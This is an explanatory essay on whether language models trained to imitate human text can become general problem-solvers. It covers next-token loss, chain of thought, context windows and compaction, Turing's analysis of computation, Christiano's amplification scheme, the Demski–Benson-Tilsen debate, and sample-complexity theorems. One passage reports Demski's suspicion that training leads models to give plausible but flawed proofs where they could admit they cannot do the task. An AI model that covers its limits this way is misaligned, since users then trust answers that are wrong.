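# Whether imitating human reasoning can yield general problem-solving, and what the context window limits

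## Imitation, reasoning steps and the context window

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, most of it by people, until it is good at predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do software agents that write code and carry out research tasks. People disagree about whether such training can produce a general problem-solver, a system able to solve whatever people can solve.

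Imitating human reasoning might yield general problem-solving because people almost always solve hard problems in small steps. An engineer makes a small inference, writes it down or keeps it in mind, makes another that depends on it, and after thousands of these has a design. A model that copied each inference well enough might arrive at the same design. But the engineer also learns about the problem as she works, and after a week her brain has changed. A language model normally stops changing when its developers finish training it, and it can take into account only the limited amount of text that fits in its context window. So even if a model can imitate a few minutes of her thinking well, it may not be able to imitate a week of it.

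Researchers compare the two using the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%. They measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it.

### How next-token training works

A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. Training takes a passage that somebody wrote and feeds the model its opening tokens. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The training program then looks up which token the writer in fact put there and computes a penalty, the log-loss:

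loss = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the writer's actual token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it based on all the preceding tokens. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The program then adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. It repeats this over an enormous number of tokens, after which the weights stay fixed.

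The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The losses over a passage therefore add up to minus the logarithm of the passage's probability, and lowering this sum raises the probability that the model assigns to what people wrote. This makes next-token training on human text a form of *imitation learning*, which is training a model to output what a demonstrator output in the same situation. Here, the demonstrators are the writers, and the situation is the text so far.

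Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, points out that in next-token training, every token is both the correct output at its own position and part of the input for every later position. In ordinary supervised learning, the learner sees a question and a final answer, and has to work out the steps between them. If a text includes those steps, next-token training also trains the model to predict each one.

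### How a predictor comes to write out steps

Training a language model produces a function that takes text and gives a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, a program picks one token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by taking the most likely one, and appends it to the text. It then runs the model on the longer text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end.

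During training, the text before each position is always the human original, which is called teacher forcing. But in use, as Malach notes, the model continues text it has been writing itself, including any mistakes.

The loop also gives the model something like scratch paper. A standard model does a limited amount of computation for each token, because the input passes once through a fixed number of processing layers, however hard the question is. Writing out intermediate results loosens that limit, since each new token brings another pass that can use the results already written. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (2024) compares this with adding two 20-digit numbers. Hardly anyone can do it in their head, but anyone who can add small numbers can do it column by column with pencil and paper.

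In a smaller case, a bakery bakes 6 trays of 24 rolls, sells 99 rolls, and packs the rest in bags of 5. How many bags does it fill? A model that answers immediately has to do a multiplication, a subtraction and a division in a single pass. If it instead writes "6 × 24 = 144", then "144 − 99 = 45", then "45 ÷ 5 = 9", it does one operation at a time, and for the last line it needs only the 45 and the 5, which are already in the text.

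Each of those lines is a *reasoning step*, a short inference of a few tokens that depends on the text before it. The sequence is a *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that a model generates before its answer and then processes as input. Worked solutions in the training text, or a user's instruction to think step by step, can lead the model to work this way without any explicit rule in the program.

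### Three places for information

The bakery problem draws on information in two places, and a small change brings in another.

The weights hold what the model learned in training, such as English, the multiplication table, and the fact that "the rest" calls for a subtraction. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account when producing the next one. People also use the term loosely for the text within that limit, which here includes the question and, as the work proceeds, the 144 and the 45. A window of 200,000 tokens holds about 150,000 English words, though long windows require a lot of computation and memory.

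Now suppose the question leaves out the 99, and the bakery keeps its sales in a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet can be any size and outlasts the conversation, but it has no effect on the answer until a program copies the relevant line into the window. That program is the *scaffold*, or harness, the software around a model that runs its tools, stores its files and selects what enters the window. A commercial chatbot's apparent memory works the same way. Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude stores information from chats in a separate database and retrieves it when needed, while the weights stay frozen. The article compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

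A model can still improve within a conversation. If two solved bakery problems that count a half-filled bag as a bag come before the question, the model will tend to count the same way. This is *in-context learning*, improvement that comes from material in the window while the weights stay the same. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* observes that this improvement is lost when the conversation ends, because nothing transfers it from the window into the weights.

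A long job can fill the window before it is done. Scaffolds commonly respond with *compaction*, which replaces the older contents of a full window with a shorter version so that the work can continue. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026), a position paper from a company with a commercial interest in the matter, calls today's models amnesiacs that start over with only a summary to guide them. How much harm this does depends on whether the summary keeps what later steps need. In the bakery problem, "45 rolls left, bags of 5" is enough for the last step, but not for a follow-up question about how many rolls were baked.

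*Continual learning* is lasting improvement from experience that continues after the initial training, but authors disagree about what should count. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a training method that splits learning between the weights, as a slow store, and an optimised context, as a fast one. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, sets a much stricter standard. His examples are a game-playing program that starts from random weights and reaches expert level by playing, and a person who spends twenty years in a new career. In both, the learner's parameters change permanently, later learning builds on earlier learning, and the learner works out things that nobody showed it.

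A reader offered Byrnes the counterexample of an agent that writes your favourite colour into a database and can look it up later. Byrnes replied that people can call this continual learning if they like, but that the agent is keeping track of information, not building new understanding. Some, but not all, of the disagreement over whether language models "can learn on the job" comes from this choice of definition.

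### Predicting a writer and acting as one

In training, imitation means matching outputs, and a model that predicts writers is different from a writer. Suppose that one pupil in ten slips on the bakery problem and writes 146 instead of 144, and that nothing earlier on the page shows which pupils will slip. The model with the lowest average loss gives 144 a probability of 0.9 and 146 a probability of 0.1. Complete confidence in 144 would incur an infinite penalty on the tenth pupil. The model has learned how answers are distributed across the class, which doesn't describe how any single pupil behaves. To produce an answer, the program around the model has to choose a token. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, it reproduces the class's error rate. If it always takes the most likely token, it writes 144 every time.

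Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of an actress. She may guess which errors a character would make and play them convincingly, but this doesn't mean she is as error-prone as the character. He adds that predicting text can be harder than writing it. People spent hours or days on much of the text on the internet, whereas a model in training has to predict each token of it in one pass through its layers. He concludes from this that the training task is harder than being a human.

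Several readers disputed that conclusion. One objected that "being a human" has no fixed level of difficulty either, and that Yudkowsky retreated in the discussion to a weaker claim, namely that being human is not enough to do the prediction task perfectly. The weaker claim seems right, and it implies that the log-loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. But that reward does not guarantee that training will find a way to improve. The log-loss also equally rewards any method that predicts the tokens of a finished proof correctly, whether or not the method resembles the days of work behind the proof. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* warns against the opposite error of treating the training objective as a description of the thinking. It argues that a human predicts sense data at the same level that a language model predicts tokens, and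 few would consider that a full account of human thought.

Developers train current systems first by imitation and then by *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high score, whether or not a person ever produced them. According to Demski in his written debate with Benson-Tilsen, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, text prediction came first. Training on human judgements of which answers are better came with ChatGPT in 2022, and training on tasks with answers that a program can check came in 2024. For the bakery problem, this last method would mean letting the model write many chains of thought, keeping the ones that end in 9, and training it to reason more like those. This requires an answer key but no human solution, so a limit on what imitation alone can achieve would not necessarily apply to current systems.

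### Possible in principle, achieved in practice

The argument that imitating human reasoning can yield general problem-solving is that people reach their results by chains of small inferences, and human writing contains a vast number of these. Next-token training can teach a model to make each inference when the preceding text calls for it, and the generating loop strings them together. Google Research's *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (2022) describes chain-of-thought prompting as applicable to "any task that a person could solve via language". In the debate with Benson-Tilsen, Demski adopts another participant's term for where this might lead, the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from some combination of what people already know. Benson-Tilsen doubts that recombination covers what people do. He holds that even small children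 mostly form a concept such as "chair" for themselves and attach the word to it afterwards, and he sees nothing comparable in language models.

Byrnes, who presses the counter-argument hardest, argues that after a month of studying a textbook, a person can make inferences that rest on concepts she did not have at the start. A model with frozen weights might imitate the person she was before that month and the person she became equally well, and still have no way of getting from the first state to the second. Some of his readers reply that the model can write notes to itself and read them back. Byrnes thinks the notes would be as opaque to the model as the textbook was.

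People on both sides confuse what is possible in principle with what has been achieved in practice. Something is possible in principle if some dataset, some setting of the weights or some amount of computing power would produce it. It is achieved in practice only when a training procedure that people can actually run produces it with realistic resources. Malach proves a result about what is possible in principle. For any function that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute efficiently, there is a dataset that would train even a very simple next-token predictor to approximate it. But the dataset has to spell out the intermediate steps, which Malach himself calls resource-intensive and often impractical. The theorem doesn't establish whether the text people happen to have written is anything like such a dataset.

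Byrnes concedes nearly all of the argument in principle. He thinks an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power, able to consider every computable explanation of what it observed, could copy another learner's entire course of learning. He also grants that a language model can emulate a Turing machine through its context window, but dismisses this as trivial because the model would not understand what the machine was doing. But he denies that a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, can copy a course of learning with a realistic amount of computation. Testing that claim requires evidence of how trained models perform on long and unfamiliar work, rather than a proof that chained tokens can compute anything.

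## The argument that short steps add up to general problem-solving

With its premises written out, the argument from small inferences to general problem-solving goes like this:

1. Any long piece of human reasoning consists of short steps.
2. Each step depends on a limited amount of material, which the person can have in view when she takes it.
3. Human writing shows enough of these steps for a model to learn them.
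4. A model that has learned the steps can take them in new orders, including orders that appear in no text.
5. So a model that imitates single steps accurately can do a wide range of tasks, including long ones that nobody has written out.

Line 5, the conclusion, assumes that the steps are reliable. Even a small error rate adds up over a long chain. It also assumes that choosing what to do next is itself a short step, and one that a model can learn from text. In long division the rule determines the next step, but in research choosing it is often the hard part.

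The argument also needs a single size of step at which premises 1, 2 and 3 are all true. If steps are as small as the firing of single nerve cells, premise 1 is almost certainly true, but nobody has written such steps down, so premise 3 fails. If they are as big as "she saw that the problem was really about symmetry", there are plenty of examples in print, but such a step may draw on years of experience that isn't on the page, so premise 2 may fail.

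### A person computing on paper

There is a good case that short steps with a limited view are enough for calculation by rule. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) wanted to show that no general method can decide which formulas of a certain logical system are provable. He therefore needed an account of everything that could count as a method, and in section 9 he gives one by describing a person, whom he calls a "computer", doing a calculation.

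The worker has a strip of paper ruled into squares and a finite stock of symbols to write in them, because with infinitely many symbols, some would differ too slightly to tell apart. He can observe at most B squares at one moment, and to see more he has to look again. He also has only a finite number of "states of mind", for the same reason that his symbols are finite. Turing doesn't think this restricts the worker much, because the worker can always avoid a more complicated state of mind by writing more on the paper.

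Turing then splits the work into operations so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. The worker can change the symbol on one observed square, or he can move his attention to a new square within a fixed distance of one he was already observing. Either operation may come with a change in his state of mind. What he does is fixed by two things:

(state of mind, observed symbols) → (operation, new state of mind)

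With m states of mind and k symbols, the left-hand side can take at most m × kᴮ values. A worker with 50 states of mind who uses ten symbols and sees three squares at a time can meet at most 50 × 10³ = 50,000 different situations. A table with 50,000 lines would therefore determine every step he takes, however long the calculation runs.

Turing saw that recognizing something can feel like a single step but takes several when there is too much to take in at a glance. A reader can usually find a numbered theorem at a glance, because the numbers in a mathematical paper rarely go much beyond 1,000. But a reader looking for Theorem 157767733443477 would have to compare the cited number with the theorem's number digit by digit, perhaps ticking off the digits in pencil.

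Like this worker, a language model can take only so much into account at once and writes one symbol at a time. But nobody could write out its table. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ different sequences, far more than people will ever write, and a model's window holds many more than ten tokens. Since human text can't show the right step for every situation, Premise 3 has to mean that the text shows enough for a model to generalise to situations the text doesn't cover, which is a much stronger claim than that there is a lot of text.

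Turing also gives a version of his argument that doesn't rely on states of mind. The worker can stop at any time, forget the calculation and resume it later, as long as he leaves a note explaining how to continue. Turing imagines a worker who does at most one step at a sitting, so each note has to enable him to carry out one step and write the next note. At any stage, the note and the symbols on the paper completely determine how far the calculation has got.

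This is close to how a language model writes a chain of thought. Each new token comes from the same weights and the text so far, as if the worker had come back to his desk remembering nothing about the job. Handing work from one context window to the next relies on the same idea, and researchers have tried such relays with people. But Turing's worker can forget the job without harm only because his method is complete before he starts, and nothing he learns along the way changes the rules he follows.

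Turing's analysis therefore supports premises 1 and 2 for mechanical work. Calculemus' *CT thesis*, a page on what makes a method mechanical, includes the condition that the method demand "no insight or ingenuity" from the person carrying it out. Turing himself describes a sequence of 0s and 1s that no machine can compute in full. Its n-th figure is 1 if n is the number of a machine that goes on printing figures for ever, and 0 otherwise. As far as Turing knew, a person might be able to work out any given number of its figures, but after enough of them would need "an essentially new method" to get more. He doesn't claim that people can always find the new method. Still, problem-solving in the ordinary sense includes finding methods, and the worker in his analysis only applies them.

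### Delegating to copies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a scheme that would extend premises 1 and 2 to questions that call for judgement. In its idealised form, a person called Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

Suppose Hugh, who is not a lawyer, has one day to decide whether a draft contract could expose a small firm to a lawsuit. He might spend the day working out which clauses make promises and what he would need to know about each one. He sends each question to a copy of himself, who either answers it or splits it up again, and he combines the answers at the end of the day. If every copy asks ten questions, down to six levels below Hugh, 1,111,111 people each work for a day. Together they do about 3,000 years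 of work, and none of them has to understand more than one day's share.

According to Yudkowsky in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano kept the working lives so short because he planned to train a system on examples of what the person does, and there would be too few examples if each one lasted a month. Anyone training an imitator faces much the same problem, since short demonstrations are far easier to collect than long ones.

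Yudkowsky published his criticisms with Christiano's replies, in which Christiano agrees that the scheme can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like. Christiano doesn't consider this a strong objection because he thinks that people, even those with only a short time, will eventually converge to good enough answers. No one has proved this. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* treats such schemes formally, but it assumes that a person can reliably solve any problem in a certain mathematical class, so it doesn't show whether real people can split up real questions.

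Yudkowsky asked how any number of smart workers who know little mathematics beyond arithmetic could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each had only one day, enough to get as far as understanding algebra. Hessian-free optimisation is a neural-network training technique that builds on second derivatives. He chose it because he could think of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for someone without calculus to use it in an engineering design. The workers could execute a program that does the inventing, one symbol at a time, but somebody would first have had to write that program. He compares workers doing this to an immortal dog that has learned to operate a Turing machine.

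The objection is to premise 2. If a step requires an understanding of calculus that takes months to acquire, a worker who is given the right pages for a day still can't take that step. Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky disagree about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and that they should look for simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differ and run the experiment. He also thought such a system could do things that seemed to him harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation.

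Yudkowsky, whose main concern was safety, argued that a system made up of good people won't necessarily do good if none of them understands what the whole is doing. His argument depends on the workers' ignorance. That ignorance matters less for what language models can solve, because they start out knowing much more. Training has already put calculus into the weights, so a model can use it from its first token. The difficulty for a model comes when a task needs a concept it never learned, especially one nobody has written about yet.

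### What follows from what people already know

In his dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski argues that a model that never acquired a new concept could still memorise all existing human knowledge and use chain-of-thought reasoning to combine it repeatedly. He thinks a future system might in this way approach the deductive closure of human knowledge, which is everything that follows from it in a finite number of steps, where each step can use the results of earlier ones. Demski expects a system that reached this closure to surpass all human experts at answering questions within their expertise, at least where the answer doesn't require the kind of creativity Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

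But a conclusion can be in the closure and still be very hard to find. Fermat's Last Theorem followed from the standard axioms of mathematics long before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. If there are ten plausible options at each step, there are 10²⁰ different chains of twenty steps, and the proof of a hard theorem takes far more than twenty. Mathematicians find such proofs because they have a sense of which steps are worth trying, and often because someone has introduced a concept that shortens the proof. So even if premise 4 is true in the sense that a model can take steps in any order, the model still has to find an order that leads to the conclusion.

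Demski's *inductive closure* goes further by adding what people could work out by generalising from examples. He bases the idea on work by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained language models on the inputs and outputs of an unspecified Python function. The models could sometimes write the function's code, although that code had never appeared in their training data. Demski imagines taking the deductive closure of human knowledge, adding everything that induction suggests, deducing what follows, and repeating.

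In that experiment, though, the models learned about the function through training, which changed their weights. The result is good evidence that training can produce knowledge that no training document states. It is much weaker evidence that a model with fixed weights could gain such knowledge by writing out steps, which is what line 5 requires.

Demski doubted that anything similar to the models he was using could reach even the deductive closure. He could discuss category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, with a model as though it were an interactive textbook, and he found no flaw in its explanations. But when he asked it to apply the same ideas in a slightly unfamiliar way, it made basic mistakes. When he asked it to prove a new theorem, it typically produced a plausible proof with a bad step, often one that assumed the conclusion. He compared the models to students who had memorised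 the textbook but done none of the exercises.

These failures count against premise 4, since the models had the relevant knowledge but couldn't combine it. Demski suspected that training was partly responsible, because it rewards models for answering the question as asked and gives them little incentive to admit when they can't. When he wrote this in 2025, he had not yet tried the category theory conversation with models trained to reason at length, so his experience is weak evidence of how well later models recombine what they have learned.

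Earlier evidence against recombination has weakened. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024) defines general reasoning as the ability to think carefully, step by step, in novel situations. Some of its best evidence that models lacked this ability came from puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. Bigger models did better on them, but their scores fell to almost nothing when researchers disguised the puzzles by changing the words. The disguises were rather unfair, because one let an object "feast" another object, which goes against the English a model has learned, and a person would have found some of the others nearly incomprehensible. According to a later note at the top of the post, o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did much better on both the plain and the disguised versions, and this is a significant reason to think that language models can reason generally.

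One forum contributor makes a narrower claim, that long reasoning traces probably have enough representational capacity to bootstrap general intelligence, given the right weights. The contributor considers this necessary for scaling to work but explicitly does not predict that scaling will work. The training process would also have to keep working as developers scale it up, and the missing capabilities would have to appear at a scale developers can afford.

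If the contributor is right, a sequence of short steps can carry out general reasoning, which supports premises 1 and 2. But the claim, like Malach's theorem, is about what is possible in principle, so it does not support premise 3.

### Whether recombination creates new concepts

Benson-Tilsen accepts part of premise 4. In his earlier essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he says that a language model's concepts can combine in new ways and support new deductions, within some scope. But he thinks these concepts are fixed and partial, and that a model can't rework them to fit a new context as people do. He thinks a trained model will at some point fail to recognise or use a new analogy, well within the range of what people can manage. He doesn't expect more training of the present kind to change this, because he thinks it mostly adds more partial concepts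 and takes a lot of data to do so.

The history of numbers shows what he might mean. Someone who knows only the real numbers can prove that none of them has a square of −1, and further valid deduction about real numbers will not overturn the proof. Mathematicians obtained a square root of −1 by enlarging the concept of a number. They could then deduce a great deal about the new numbers, but the enlargement itself did not follow from the old ones.

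In the dialogue, Benson-Tilsen describes the missing ability as having ideas "originarily", which means being the source of one's own grasp of an idea instead of copying it. The idea needn't be new to the world. A child who forms the concept of a chair for herself has it originarily, even though billions of people had it before her. A test that only checks whether a model's output is new would therefore miss part of what he means.

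He also thinks people misread the evidence. When a person makes certain remarks about category theory, we can reasonably infer that she has a feel for the underlying objects. She can recognise them in an unfamiliar setting, or change one of their properties and have some sense of what would still be true. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he calls this inference broken for language models, because their developers optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and well supplied with examples. If he is right, a model might imitate an expert's steps very well on familiar material but go wrong on unfamiliar material. That would be a problem for line 5, which assumes that accuracy measured on known steps carries over to long, unfamiliar tasks.

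Which premise his objection defeats depends on how people form concepts. If they do it by some process that doesn't break down into short inferences, premise 1 is false for some of the most important human reasoning. If they do it through a long series of small inferences that they don't write down, premise 1 holds but premise 3 fails. In the dialogue he leans towards the second explanation. He argues that mathematicians leave nearly all their false starts and discarded ideas out of what they publish, so the published text that a model trains on contains only the large jumps in reasoning.

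One of Demski's replies was that current models are already slightly creative, and he cited the experiment with the hidden Python function as evidence. Benson-Tilsen answered that the models in that experiment only attached a label to mental elements they already had. He seems to be right, or at least the experiment doesn't show otherwise. A short Python function is a new arrangement of operations that appear many times in a language model's training data.

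Demski's reply about theorem-proving is more persuasive. He expects models to improve at it by developing better tactics in their chains of thought, and he thinks they will at some point have to invent new abstractions as they go to understand the problem at hand. Introducing a concept often looks like a short step on the page, which helps his case. Mathematical writing is full of sentences that begin "let" or "we call", and a model can certainly learn to produce them. It is harder to say whether it can learn to produce the useful ones, because the line that introduces a square root of −1, for example, doesn't show how someone saw that it was worth having.

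They also disagreed about how much text a learner needs, which bears on premise 3. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train models on roughly the amount of language a person learns from. Some have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen asked what the point was, since GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski answered that he would once have predicted this result to be impossible. He had thought that models need so much data because they memorise many separate cases where a person would use one generalisation. If a small research effort could get this far, he thinks a large one might reach GPT-4's level or beyond.

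Demski also worried that "creativity" may end up meaning whatever models can't do yet. Even a calculator literally goes beyond recorded human knowledge when it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. No one would call that creative, but it's hard to say where creativity begins between the calculator and the mathematician. Benson-Tilsen didn't offer a sharp line, and said his descriptions were hints towards something that neither he nor Demski could yet describe clearly. Without a definition, his objection is hard to test, but it could still be right.

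Demski then questioned how much creativity is needed. Suppose models only get good at finding every existing idea about AI, combining them and turning the result into working code. A professor's plan that would have taken generations of graduate students thirty years might then take a few weeks, and the people involved could supply any missing concepts. This concedes a lot to Benson-Tilsen, because the model would still cover a wide range of tasks, as line 5 says, but would no longer do everything people do. Benson-Tilsen agreed that such help could speed up research, but he doubted that it would more than double the pace of the work that matters, because he thinks the crucial ideas come out of long struggle and more free time doesn't produce them faster.

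By the end of the exchange, Demski had lowered his probability of an intelligence explosion before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. He still expected larger models to get better at combining concepts they already have. He was less sure that the models of the time could form new concepts from material in the context window and so improve their understanding of an unfamiliar field as they worked. He wrote that perhaps they could do this to a limited extent, or perhaps basically not at all. He expected scale to help a little with this and deliberate innovation to help much more.

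Benson-Tilsen predicted that for the next few years language models probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own, or come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as the ones people come up with. A model could prove very hard theorems without refuting the prediction about concepts, because a proof may need only concepts that people already have. He didn't think a benchmark would settle the matter either, since benchmark tasks tend to be short, clearly scored and similar to one another, and he would expect a good imitator to look most like a thinker on tasks of that kind.

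## What chained steps can compute with a fixed window

Mathematicians can prove or disprove part of the argument from small steps. They define a very simple kind of step, let a program apply it repeatedly to its own output, and work out what a chain of these steps can compute that a single step can't.

The smallest interesting case has two input bits, a and b, each either 0 or 1. Their exclusive or, XOR for short, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A *linear step* multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a fixed threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Two such steps compute XOR:

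c = 1 if a + b ≥ 1.5, otherwise 0

d = 1 if a + b − 2c ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0

| a | b | a + b | c | a + b − 2c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bit c marks the case in which both inputs are 1, and the step that computes d then subtracts 2.

No single linear step can do this. Such a step would have two weights, u and v, and a threshold θ. The inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so θ must be greater than 0. The inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so u must be at least θ, and the inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so v must be at least θ. But then u + v is at least 2θ, which is more than θ because θ is positive, so the inputs 1 and 1 also give 1 when they should give 0.

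The chain works because it rounds to 0 or 1 between steps. If c were an unrounded weighted sum of a and b, then a + b − 2c would also be a weighted sum of a and b, and the chain could compute no more than a single step can. In a language model, the rounding happens when the model picks a token. Malach points out that this rounding lets a chain of linear predictors compute functions that are not linear.

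### Learning when the text shows the steps

Malach's theorem extends the XOR trick to every function that a Turing machine can compute efficiently. It relies on the standard fact that a circuit whose gates are all linear steps can carry out a t-step Turing machine computation, with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with t. If the gates are ordered so that each comes after the gates it depends on, a predictor can write their outputs one after another as tokens. A chain of T tokens can therefore compute whatever a circuit with T gates computes.

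Fitting the weights of one linear step to examples of its inputs and outputs is an old problem with fast solutions. If the training text includes the output of every gate, it contains such examples for each gate, so training can recover the gates separately. For XOR, the text would contain lines such as "1 1 1 0", which give the values of a, b, c and d. If the lines leave out c, the learner has to compute d from a and b in one linear step, which is impossible.

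In Malach's proof, these spelled-out steps come from a linear model that already simulates the Turing machine in question, so whoever prepares the data must already have a program for the task. The theorem shows that a simple learner can copy a method from a complete record of that method being carried out, but it does not cover finding one.

Recording intermediate steps can make a task much easier to learn, as Malach shows with parity, which generalises XOR. The input is n bits, and the answer is whether an unknown subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. Standard gradient descent on questions and answers alone needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps, about 10¹⁵ for 50 bits. If the training text also includes some well-chosen intermediate bits, a linear predictor can learn the task efficiently, and the number of these bits grows only with the logarithm of n.

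A more powerful step makes the chain shorter. If one step can take the parity of up to k bits, about n/k steps are enough for n bits. But the resources needed to learn such a step with the usual methods grow exponentially with k. The argument from small steps therefore also depends on the size of the step, and for parity we can calculate how that size affects both the length of the chain and the difficulty of learning each step.

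### One rule for every step

Malach's construction allows a different linear predictor at every position in the chain, as does the XOR calculation, which uses one rule for c and another for d. A language model, however, uses the same weights at every position. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues studied this more realistic case in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025). In their setting, a single rule generates all T tokens of the chain, and the last token is the answer.

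Using one rule throughout greatly reduces the number of examples a learner needs. Once the rule is fixed, so is the whole chain from any given question. There are therefore no more possible ways of answering than there are rules, however long the chains are. For a finite family F of rules, Joshi and colleagues show that this many examples are enough:

m = (2/ε) × (ln |F| + ln (1/δ))

Here |F| is the number of rules, ε is the error rate we are willing to accept, and δ is the probability that an unrepresentative training sample makes the learner exceed that rate. With about a million possible rules (2²⁰), an error rate of 5% and a δ of 1%, the formula gives about 740 examples. T does not appear in the formula, so this number is the same whether the chains have ten steps or ten thousand. If each of 1,000 steps had its own rule, there would be |F|¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and the formula would give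 about 555,000 examples.

Many families of rules are infinite, for example linear steps with any real numbers as weights. Joshi and colleagues measure these by their VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the family can label in every possible way. It now matters whether the training data includes the chain or only the question and the answer:

| Family of rules | Examples needed, chain shown | Examples needed, chain hidden |
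|---|---|---|
| Finite, with \|F\| members | proportional to log \|F\| | proportional to log \|F\| |
| VC dimension d | proportional to d × log T | proportional to d × T |

A chain of T tokens gives T examples of the same rule, while a bare answer gives only the result of applying it T times. For some families of rules, learning from bare answers unavoidably takes a factor of T more examples, and with fewer than dT/2 examples any learner will probably get at least a quarter of new questions wrong. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) proves limits of this kind by making the target's answers depend on coin tosses, so that every learner is right only half the time on questions the training sample leaves open.

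With the chain shown, even the log T factor is unnecessary. Zhiyuan Li's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a bound that doesn't depend on T. According to *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), learning to generate a long chain is no harder, in terms of the number of examples, than learning to generate one token. The same paper calls the learner that achieves this far from practical.

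The number of training examples needed can be huge even if it doesn't depend on T. A model with a billion 16-bit weights can implement up to 2 to the power of 16 billion rules, for which the formula for finite families gives more than 400 billion examples. Such formulas cover the worst case and usually overstate what training needs, but they show that reusing a rule removes only the extra examples that long chains would require. The model must still learn the rule itself, which may take a very large number of examples if the rule covers all of human reasoning.

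### When the answers are not enough

Hiding the chain also makes learning computationally harder, and this may matter more than the number of examples. Joshi and colleagues show that if the data includes the chain, linear programming can find a suitable linear rule in polynomial time. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn chains of linear steps from questions and answers alone, assuming that certain shallow circuits are hard to learn. That assumption would follow from the security of RSA encryption. On the order of d² questions and answers are enough to determine a good rule for any length of chain, where d is now the number of recent bits the rule uses, but extracting the rule from them would take too long.

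Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) reach the same split by a different route in *Position*, a paper on why deep networks succeed. They prove that any function a computer can calculate in polynomial time breaks down into a polynomial number of simpler functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. Long work can therefore be split into short steps that each use only a few values, provided some efficient program can already do the work. But knowing that a breakdown exists isn't enough to find it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all such functions from inputs and outputs. Training data for each of the simpler functions removes this obstacle, and they derive a version of Malach's theorem as a corollary.

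These hardness results are about the worst case. Danhofer and colleagues list several natural families of functions that algorithms can learn efficiently from answers alone, and they think real tasks often have enough structure to avoid the worst case. Unless much of modern cryptography is insecure, there is no general method for recovering hidden steps from answers, but a model may not need to have seen the steps of every task it learns.

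### A single neuron

Joshi and colleagues could make one linear rule imitate a whole circuit, but the length of their chain grew exponentially with the circuit's depth, and they left open whether a shorter chain was possible. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) shows that it is. One neuron (a linear rule followed by a threshold or another function), applied repeatedly to its own output, can simulate any circuit of s gates in a number of steps proportional to s², regardless of the circuit's depth. A single neuron can therefore simulate any Turing machine that runs in polynomial time.

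XOR shows why this is difficult. Suppose one linear rule has to produce both c and d in the sequence a, b, c, d. The rule has one weight for each preceding position. When it produces c, the token two places back is a. Since a = 1 and b = 0 must give c = 0, the weight for that position has to be below the threshold. When it produces d, the token two places back is b. Since a = 0 and b = 1 must give d = 1, the same weight has to reach the threshold, which contradicts the first requirement.

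Magen and colleagues avoid such clashes by spacing out the useful tokens so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. If four gates write their outputs at positions 1, 2, 5 and 7, the distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so every connection between gates has its own weight. At positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, the distance 1 would occur three times. Mathematicians call a set whose pairwise distances all differ a Sidon set, and one with s members can fit into the numbers up to about s². The neuron writes 0 at the positions in between, and a fixed encoding spaces out the input in a similar way.

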